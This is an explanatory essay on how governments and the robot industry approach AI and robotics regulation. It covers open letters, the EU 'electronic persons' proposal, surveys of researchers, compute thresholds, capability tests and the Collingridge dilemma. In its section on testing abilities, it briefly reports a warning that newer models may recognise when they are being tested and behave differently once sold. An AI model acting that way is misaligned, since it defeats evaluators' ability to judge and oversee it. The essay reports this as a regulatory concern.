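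The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" for raising the alarm, because their companies were building technologies that others could turn into weapons. They also warned, "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." They were arguing for early control, a binding rule that governments adopt before anyone has observed the harm it aims to prevent. Leading roboticists had dismissed Musk when he made much the same case about AI as a whole. But executives and founders from Denmark's Universal Robots and France's Aldebaran, which makes humanoid robots, signed the weapons letter. Signing did not necessarily mean supporting a complete ban. Fortune (2017) noted that the press release demanded one, while the letter was more cautious.

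In the October 2022 open letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also called on policymakers to prohibit misuse, perhaps because the pledge binds only the companies that signed it. Like Brooks's advice to ban what weapons do, the pledge restricts how robots are used without limiting how capable they may become.

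### Electronic persons

European roboticists had meanwhile been arguing over a proposal to change the legal status of robots. A draft motion in the European Parliament, dated 31 May 2016, called on the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" with rights and obligations. It also proposed a register that would link each smart robot to a fund covering its legal liabilities. The closest existing model is a company, which can sign contracts and pay damages without being human.

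The German industry association VDMA, which represented companies including Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, objected within weeks. In Reuters' *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016), Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran VDMA's robotics department, said that such a framework might come in 50 years but not in 10. He thought it would be "very bureaucratic" and would stunt the development of robotics, but he acknowledged that self-driving cars would soon need a legal framework.

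The Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017. As RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) explains, the resolution kept responsibility with humans for the time being and asked the Commission to analyse a special legal status for robots in the long run. In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives, urged the Commission to drop the idea. By 8 June there were 257 signatories.

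Their main reason was nearly the reverse of Schwarzkopf's complaint that personhood would burden manufacturers. The law professor Nathalie Nevejans, who led the campaign, said that it would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, called it "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (Delcker, 2018) reports that some manufacturers supported the proposal, which gives Sharkey's suspicion some weight. Schwarzkopf could still have been right about the paperwork, since a scheme can require registration and insurance at the start and reduce a manufacturer's liability later. A simple count of the proposal's opponents would group Sharkey with the VDMA, even though he wanted manufacturers to be held responsible for more.

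The signatories wanted EU rules for robotics and AI, which they considered "pertinent" to guaranteeing safety and security, as Digital Watch's *AI experts concerned about the idea of granting legal status to robots* reports. Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, adds that they wanted the rules to foster innovation and take account of social, psychological and ethical effects. Mady Delvaux, the member of the Parliament responsible for the report, replied that they had read only part of it. She told Agence Europe that the report merely requested a study, and that she personally preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, a position close to the signatories' own.

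One signatory's reasons, published on the RENFORCE Blog, are relevant to capability regulation more widely. The resolution defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". The signatory objected that even the Game of Life, a simple computer program in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, could be described as taking decisions. No robot is free of external influence either, since somebody has to build it. A law that applies only to autonomous robots needs a definition that separates them from other machines, and the resolution's definition failed to do so. The signatory thought the EU should give priority to safety rules and used killer robots as the example.

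Sharkey had another complaint that applies directly to Geneva. He said that bringing a show robot to the UN and "giving nations the wrong idea of what robotics can do" was very dangerous, because lawmakers are not engineers and have no reason to doubt what they see. He did not object to show robots as such. Delcker reports that some researchers thought no robot had done more to spread false notions about robotics than Hanson Robotics' Sophia, which was on the UN's podium again five years later.

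### What the robot industry has asked for since

By 2021 the industry's complaint had shifted from a distant legal status to the cost of selling a machine. The VDMA's robotics arm joined the International Federation of Robotics and two other bodies in criticising the EU's proposed AI Act and its new rules for machinery. According to ANSA (2021), they supported the aims of safety and human rights but objected to mandatory third-party certification, in which an outside body rather than the manufacturer checks a product. They predicted severe damage to small businesses, robotics companies and innovation. These organisations knew the industry well, but their members would have had to pay for the checks.

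Brooks is sceptical about controlling AI, but he treats certification as an ordinary part of robotics. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, written in September 2025, he advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Such robots pump large amounts of energy into their motors to keep their balance. Doubling a small robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight and, by Brooks's estimate, the energy too. When the robot falls, its metal legs can swing freely and injure anyone in the way. He expected that humanoids would not be certified to work among people until someone invented a much safer way for them to walk. This was a prediction, not a call for new law, but he did not suggest relaxing the approvals. He apparently sees no conflict between strict safety checks on a machine that can fall on someone and opposition to general control of AI research.

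In the United States, robot makers have lately asked for more government involvement, though not for limits on AI. Michael Robbins heads AUVSI, a trade association for robotics and uncrewed vehicles that calls itself the world's largest. Robbins (2026), in *Robots Made in America*, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 21 April that China had installed 276,288 industrial robots in 2023, against 37,587 in the United States. He said that the country still led in much of the research but was failing to turn it into production. His main requests were:

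- a national strategy for robotics, including training for workers
- federal money, tax credits and test sites to help American companies make and adopt robots
- restrictions on government purchases of ground robots from companies linked to foreign adversaries
- powers to keep such companies' technology, including the laser sensors that robots use to map their surroundings, out of critical infrastructure.

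None of the restrictions on the list would limit what an AI system can do. They would depend mainly on who made a robot rather than how it is used, although some would apply only in sensitive places. Robbins gave security reasons for them, saying that a connected robot records the layout of the buildings it works in, that an intruder might take control of it remotely, and that its maker keeps access through software updates. He also argued that Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with state intelligence. These concerns are real, and he cited a case in which outsiders had reached a commercial robot's controls and video feed. The restrictions would also keep some of his members' strongest competitors out of the American government market.

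Both sides of the argument about regulation have cited rivalry with China. Scharping quotes the writer Martin Ford, who said in 2017 that calls to restrict AI were misplaced partly because the United States could not risk falling behind. Robbins cited the rivalry to argue for restrictions, but only on foreign machines. The rivalry has also divided robot companies. Boston Dynamics and Unitree signed the same pledge against arming robots. Less than four years later, in March 2026, Matthew Malchano of Boston Dynamics testified at a House hearing on the security risks of Chinese AI and robotics that named Unitree in its title.

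### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports on what its University College London team believes is the largest survey of AI researchers. The team collected authors' names from 43,325 papers in an online repository and invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of the 7,595 people who started it, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed the 4,260 responses that were complete and came with consent. The published response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses come from about 4.3 per cent of the people invited.

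The researchers acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Also, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and only 8 per cent worked in China. The sample is therefore a better guide to English-language academic opinion than to opinion inside the companies that build the most capable models.

Eighty-seven per cent of these researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an earlier official survey. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 of them wrote an answer, and nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use AI. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act on human values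 and stay under human control, were the main worry for 4.0 per cent, and existential risk for 3.4 per cent.

The survey can't establish that AI researchers prefer use regulation and see little need for capability regulation. Respondents named only their greatest worry, and a person who named misinformation might also want strict limits on the most powerful systems. Four per cent named regulation itself, but that category combined people who feared too much regulation, too little regulation and bad regulation. The published results include no question on whether the law should limit AI capabilities.

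They do show support for holding developers to account. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts, which is close to what Sharkey and Nevejans had argued about robots. Only one in four would let AI companies train their models on any publicly available text or images. Most also thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Evidently, people who are enthusiastic about AI quite often also want to constrain the companies that make it.

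Other surveys are consistent with this. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 people whom Pew classed as AI experts. They were more optimistic than the American public but also wanted more regulation, though this result does not show which kind. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others. The largest group, 40.9 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

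### Regulating now, later or never

One survey asked researchers about the timing of a rule that would depend on an AI system's characteristics rather than its use. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and to 825 US adults chosen to represent the country. They asked about AI with subjective experience, defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. The median researcher put the chance that such a system existed at 1 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 per cent.

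| Statement about AI with subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Governments should never regulate it | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |
| Governments should ban it | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
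| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% agreed, 14% disagreed | 46% agreed, 25% disagreed |

Each person saw seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so about 290 researchers and 410 members of the public responded to each one. With groups of that size, the 25-point gap on regulating now is far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers' 41 to 40 split is a statistical tie.

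In the first two rows, 78 per cent of researchers rejected "never" but only 41 per cent accepted "now". If the people who saw the two statements were alike, at least 37 per cent of researchers rejected permanent inaction without supporting immediate regulation. They may want regulation later or be undecided about when. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 4 per cent for the public. Researchers therefore disagree mainly about when governments should regulate, rather than whether they ever may.

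Subjective experience is an unusual trigger for a law, and a researcher who would wait to regulate on that basis might not wait to regulate an AI that could help someone build a weapon. The answer about safeguards is also vague, because the statement did not specify which risks the safeguards should prevent or who faced them. Still, the survey comes closer than the others to the question AFP put to the robots. Unlike Desdemona and Ai-Da, a large share of the researchers surveyed would put off answering that question.

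More recent polls of the public show considerable unease about AI's progress. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, reported that three quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, reports that 64 per cent of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, and that 8 per cent think development is too slow. The AP-NORC question was about speed, not law, and someone might want companies to slow down without trusting Congress to make them. It is also unclear from these polls how far the public and researchers differ today, because both detailed surveys of researchers date from mid-2024 and AI has advanced a great deal since.

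### Employer, field and expected progress

The London survey partly tests whether researchers' views follow their employers' interests. Respondents who worked for companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 per cent against 4), which is not an obviously self-serving answer. The best test is the question on training data, because a strict rule would cost AI companies money. Forty-three per cent of researchers in industry would allow training only with the creator's explicit permission, against 47 per cent in academic jobs, a difference that was not significant. Organisations follow their interests more visibly. The VDMA opposed certification that its members would have to pay for, and AUVSI requested restrictions on its members' competitors.

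No one can say whether roboticists as a field differ from AI researchers without a survey that covers both. Roboticists' public statements do concentrate on physical machines, such as self-driving cars, armed drones and humanoid robots that can fall over. That could reflect a difference in outlook, or it could be because reporters and legislators ask roboticists about robots.

Differences in expected progress do not fully explain the quarrel of 2017. Musk thought that dangerous AI might come soon and his critics thought it was far off, but Walsh expected slow progress and still wanted regulation immediately. In the London survey, 51 per cent of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. They were more likely than the sceptics to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.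 Belief in powerful AI can evidently lead people to favour faster development as well as caution. However, researchers who think it inevitable do not necessarily expect it soon.

Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public when there would be an even chance of AI with subjective experience. The median answer in both groups was 2050, and a statistical test that combined all the forecasts found no significant difference between the groups. Different timelines therefore cannot explain the 25-point gap in support for regulating now, though they may still explain disagreement within each group. The public did see more danger, as 59 per cent thought that such systems would threaten humanity more than other AI, compared with 46 per cent of researchers.

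## Regulating what AI can do and regulating what it is used for

Rodney Brooks challenged advocates of control to say who would have to do what differently. Governments have since given several answers, which differ mainly in what makes a duty apply. A duty may depend on how capable an AI model is, what it is used for, or how likely a machine is to injure someone. A roboticist can consistently support one of these rules and oppose another.

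### Where the line runs

Capability regulation depends on what an AI system can do, and use regulation depends on what people do with it. A rule regulates use if its duties change when the same system is given a different job. It regulates capability if its duties change when a much weaker system is given the same job. Some rules meet both conditions and so regulate both use and capability.

Two older bodies of law also cover robots. Product safety rules apply to a type of product, such as a machine or a toy, and require the manufacturer to deal with its hazards before selling it. Liability rules make someone pay for harm after it occurs. The prospect of paying can influence what a company builds, but the rules don't specify in advance what it must do.

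If Grace, the nursing robot, and Desdemona, the stage performer, shared one powerful language model, the four kinds of rule would apply to them as follows.

| Kind of rule | What makes it apply | The nursing robot | The stage performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability regulation | The model's abilities, or the computation that went into training it | The model's developer must test and secure the model | Exactly the same duties |
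| Use regulation | The job | Duties about patient care, such as human oversight | Few duties, perhaps only telling the audience that it is a machine |
| Product safety | The type of machine and its physical hazards | It must not crush a patient's hand | It must not topple off the stage |
| Liability | Harm to somebody | Compensation for an injured patient | Compensation for an injured spectator |

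Another difference is that the capability rule applies to the company that trained the model, which may never have heard of either robot, while the other rules mostly apply to the robot's maker or the hospital or theatre that runs it.

Actual rules on use can be more specific than a job title. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine practices that the European Union's main AI law prohibits, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A robot that read employees' emotions from their faces in an office could break that prohibition. The same software used at a concert would instead be "high-risk", a category the law allows subject to conditions. Not everything a nursing robot does counts as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce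 risks to health, safety or property. Software for making small talk with patients would not normally qualify, but a system that noticed a fall and called a nurse might.

The newest prohibition, in effect since 2 December 2026, is harder to classify because it restricts selling and using AI systems but depends partly on what they can do. It concerns systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The amending regulation expressly leaves developers free to build the technical ability to generate images. But a company can also break the rule by selling a general image generator intended for something else, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not put adequate safeguards in place. A weaker generator that could not make realistic images would raise no problem.

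### From disclosure to prohibition

Governments have a range of instruments for regulating capability, listed here roughly from mildest to strictest.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who measures | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The release of a model, often one above a set size | The developer | Publish or file information about the model, its risks and any accidents |
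| Testing before release | A planned release of a model that might have a dangerous ability | The developer, an outside auditor or a government laboratory | Run the tests or give the testers access, then share the results |
| Threshold duties | Training computation or a test score above a set figure | Usually the developer, with a regulator able to check | Assess and reduce risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents |
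| Licensing | A plan to train or release a model above a set level | A regulator, using evidence from the developer | Show that the model is safe enough and wait for permission |
| Pause | A stated level of capability or computation, for a limited time | A regulator or inspectors | Stop training or releasing models above that level |
| Prohibition | A stated level or kind of system, with no end date | Inspectors, perhaps from several countries | Not build it |

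The order is approximate, since a licence that the regulator never refuses is milder than a demanding set of tests. Thresholds can also trigger any of the other instruments. The largest step is to licensing. The first three instruments let a developer release a model unless somebody has grounds to stop it, whereas licensing requires approval first, so delay or indecision by the regulator has the same effect as a refusal.

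Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe three points at which an American regulator could require a licence: before training, before a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers it has learned, which let others run it themselves), and before customers get access to it online. They cite precedents in aviation, where regulators approve an aircraft's design and then its production; in medicine, where regulators review a drug in stages; and in nuclear power, where a plant has needed separate permits for construction and operation. Mark and Scher think licensing could survive in court, but only if Congress passed a new law authorising it. They also worry that federal agencies write rules too slowly for AI. Licensing could also conflict with free speech law, because American courts have sometimes treated software as expression. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms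 but probably not weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless.

The 2023 pause letter set a capability trigger by covering only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but it gave no way to measure "more powerful". A pause without a fixed end can be hard to tell from a prohibition. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades. People could continue to use existing AI in the meantime.

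All of these instruments depend on someone being able to check what a developer has done. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether they are right depends partly on what auditors have to measure, since computation is easier to measure than ability.

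### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the form computers use for fractions and very large values. For language models, engineers use a well-known approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model predicts the next token, each parameter is used in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

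Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The EU applies its strictest duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier models (the most advanced general models) applies above 10^26. The example model used 3.6 × 10^25, so its developer would have to assess and reduce serious risks in Europe but would have no duties under California's frontier law.

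The approximation should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters, the result would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the EU law, also counts computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating artificial training data, which raises the total. Developers can also work from their hardware records, since the Commission's guidance accepts estimates based on either chip use or the model's design, according to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. For example, 16,000 chips that each averaged 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25.

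Robot makers seldom train large models themselves, but many adapt one to a character. The EU guidelines treat a company that significantly modifies a model as a provider with its own duties. As a guide, Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives a threshold of more than a third of the original training computation. For the example model, a third would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Desdemona's makers could give that model a new personality by training it on 100 million tokens of rock-star dialogue, which would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or 50,000 times less.

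Scher and colleagues would set much lower limits. They would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. Training the example model takes 36 times their upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, also exceeds it, at about 4 × 10^24 operations by their estimate. To make evasion difficult, they would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could produce stronger models within the computing limit.

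### Why the lines age

A compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate how much compute a model will need before training begins. Large training runs take a lot of planning, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the AI Act is based on the assumption that developers will know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. But the law is meant to address what models can do, and the relation between capability and compute keeps changing.

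In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months, so the cost fell unusually fast on this test.

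These are the costs of running models, not of training them, and cheaper hardware may account for part of the fall, so regulators cannot simply divide a legal threshold by 13 each year. But training has also become more efficient. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise the ability of models trained with a given amount of computation. If, for example, the computation needed for a certain level of ability halved every year, a developer who needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations today would need 1.8 × 10^25 next year and 0.9 × 10^25 the year after. The third model would be as capable as the first but would fall below the European threshold.

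A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Recital 111 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. As the leading models improve, a model just above the 10^25 threshold may no longer be close to them, but the law still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and it can designate a model below it. A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The text in force in late July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

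### Testing abilities directly

The alternative is to give the model tasks and record how many it completes. To test for hacking ability, for instance, evaluators might give it programs with known security flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds and exploits. The duties would then apply only to models that did well enough on the tests, regardless of size.

Test scores depend heavily on how the evaluators run the test. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 5 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, and a determined attacker could easily make 20 attempts. Better tools or a longer time limit can also raise the chance of success. A rule based on a test score therefore has to specify the conditions as well as the score, and a failure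 shows only that the model failed under those conditions. Finke and Casper warn that newer models may be better at recognising a test. Such a model might behave differently once it is on sale.

Tests also come late, because developers can't test a model until they have trained it. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better after its release. It therefore makes sense to use computation as an early, crude screen and tests for the final decision. The EU's rules roughly allow this, although a developer that wants to escape the presumption must provide the evidence.

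### The law in December 2026

| Rule | Does it regulate AI capability? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes, mainly through training computation | Applies since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Mostly no, though the ban on intimate images is mixed | Eight apply since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
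| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | No, it depends on use or on product safety | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's frontier law | Yes, above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's frontier law | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US voluntary framework | Yes, through a secret test of cyber abilities | Reportedly complete since August 2026 |
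| US export-control order against Anthropic | In effect, but only for named models | Models restored in July 2026 |
| Robot safety rules and standards | No, they concern physical hazards | In force, with more in preparation |

The European Parliament research service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data, comply with copyright law, and share information with regulators and with companies that build on the model. If training took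 more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets this threshold or is expected to. The provider makes the first measurement itself and must explain how it calculated the figure.

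The EU's category depends on more than a model's abilities. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model that falls below the threshold, it can consider the model's number of users as well as its autonomy and access to tools. A model with modest abilities could therefore qualify if very many people use it.

The July 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the required standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Act's capability rules needed less preparation because they concern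 a fairly small number of developers and the Commission alone enforces them. They took effect six months after the first eight prohibitions and well before the high-risk rules will.

California and New York chose a higher threshold and lighter duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it does not require state approval before a model is released. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, is similar but gives developers 72 hours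 to report an incident. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and a model's capability determines whether they apply. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so the two acts may not last in their present form.

The federal government took a different route with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It ordered officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

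This is an unusually direct form of capability regulation, since the trigger is a test of ability with no compute threshold. It is also narrow, because a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass it, but also prevents independent researchers from checking whether it is any good.

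Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it did so under pressure from the administration.

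The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The order's text contradicts them, but a developer that has just seen a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to cooperate. Still, a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to apply, and this one lacked both. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Even supporters of licensing may object to that. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" while agreeing with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe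 releases. It also voiced a suspicion that the administration's long feud with the company mattered more than anything the model could do, in which case the order only appeared to regulate capabilities.

### Rules for the robot's body

Humanoid robots come under machinery law whatever AI model they run. In the EU, a new Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027. The July 2026 amendment removed AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements because manufacturers might have faced overlapping rules. The Commission must instead add equivalent protections to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Most of a robot maker's AI safety duties will therefore be in the Machinery Regulation, along with its duties about moving parts.

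International standards supply the technical detail, and which one applies also depends largely on the robot's job. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as a mobile servant in someone's home, but excludes medical devices, so whether it covers a nursing robot could depend on what the maker says the robot is for. Neither standard suits a walking humanoid very well. The usual emergency response is to cut the power, but a two-legged robot falls over without power, which is the hazard behind Brooks's advice to stay three metres away. A committee has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to actively keep their balance.

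These standards limit one kind of capability, the force and speed a robot may use near people. Robot makers have worked under such limits for decades. But a robot could meet them all while running a language model of any strength, because none of the standards measures what the model can do.

The distinction is less clear when software that learns performs a machine's safety functions. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires an outside assessor for safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning. An ordinary sensor that stops a robot's arm when someone comes close would not need that assessment, but a learning system doing the same job could. The requirement therefore depends on how the software works as well as what it is for. The robot industry had objected to mandatory outside certification in 2021.

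## What it means to regulate too early or too late

Any of these rules could come too early and restrict something harmless or miss the real danger, or come too late to undo the damage. Researchers seem to disagree more about when governments should act than about whether they ever should, at least on AI with subjective experience. But people who call a rule early or late often measure its timing from different events.

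### Early by which clock

Lawmakers can adopt a rule before any system has the capability in question, before anyone has observed the harm, or before the harm becomes irreversible. The same rule can be early by one of these measures and late by another. "Early control" normally means adopting a rule before anyone has observed the harm.

The European Parliament's 2016 draft on electronic persons was early by all three clocks, since nobody had built a robot that plausibly needed a legal personality. The pause letter of 2023 was early by the capability clock, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images, in effect since December 2026, was late by the capability and harm clocks, because image generators already existed and people had used them against real victims. The ban may still protect people who haven't been targeted yet, but it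 can't retrieve pictures that have already spread.

Opponents who call a rule premature usually mean that nobody has seen the harm yet, while supporters who warn that it will soon be too late usually mean that the harm will be permanent. Both can be right about the same rule if the first harm anyone sees is permanent. For example, a developer that publishes a powerful model's weights cannot get the copies back after somebody misuses one.

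European law sometimes lets governments act before they are certain of a harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2003 judgment of the EU's highest court on the precautionary principle, in a case involving Monsanto's Italian subsidiary. Under this principle, governments may restrict a product when studies cannot establish whether a risk exists or how large it is, provided that real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory. The principle permits early control, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular control is worthwhile.

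### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, he argued, people must know that it has or will have those effects, and they must be able to change it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his argument that these conditions are seldom met at the same time. While a technology is new and people could still control it, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

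Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but by then the car was what Collingridge called entrenched. Other technologies had come to depend on it, so changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help, but he didn't conclude that control was hopeless. He recommended "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his related advice to keep several technical options open and to be wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train leading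 AI models have most of these features. He also thought that competition between companies or countries narrows the options, because rivals concentrate on improving one technology and stop exploring alternatives.

Croy objects mainly that corrigibility costs money. A developer has to decide how much to spend on detecting and correcting errors, and that depends on how bad the errors are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. Croy replies that people are seldom so ignorant, and that if they were, they might as well choose at random. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because people already had long experience of cars.

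This objection seems right, and it makes the dilemma less severe for AI than it first appears. Regulators in 2026 know a good deal about chatbots and industrial robots, though much less about systems that nobody has built. Laws can become entrenched too. Once companies have hired compliance staff and paid for certification, some will defend a bad rule because it keeps out competitors. Collingridge's advice therefore applies to regulators as well, and the case for an early rule is stronger if lawmakers can easily repeal it.

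### The pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma would exist even if parliaments could pass laws overnight, because they would still not know which laws to pass. The pacing problem, by contrast, is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others have no meaningful oversight.

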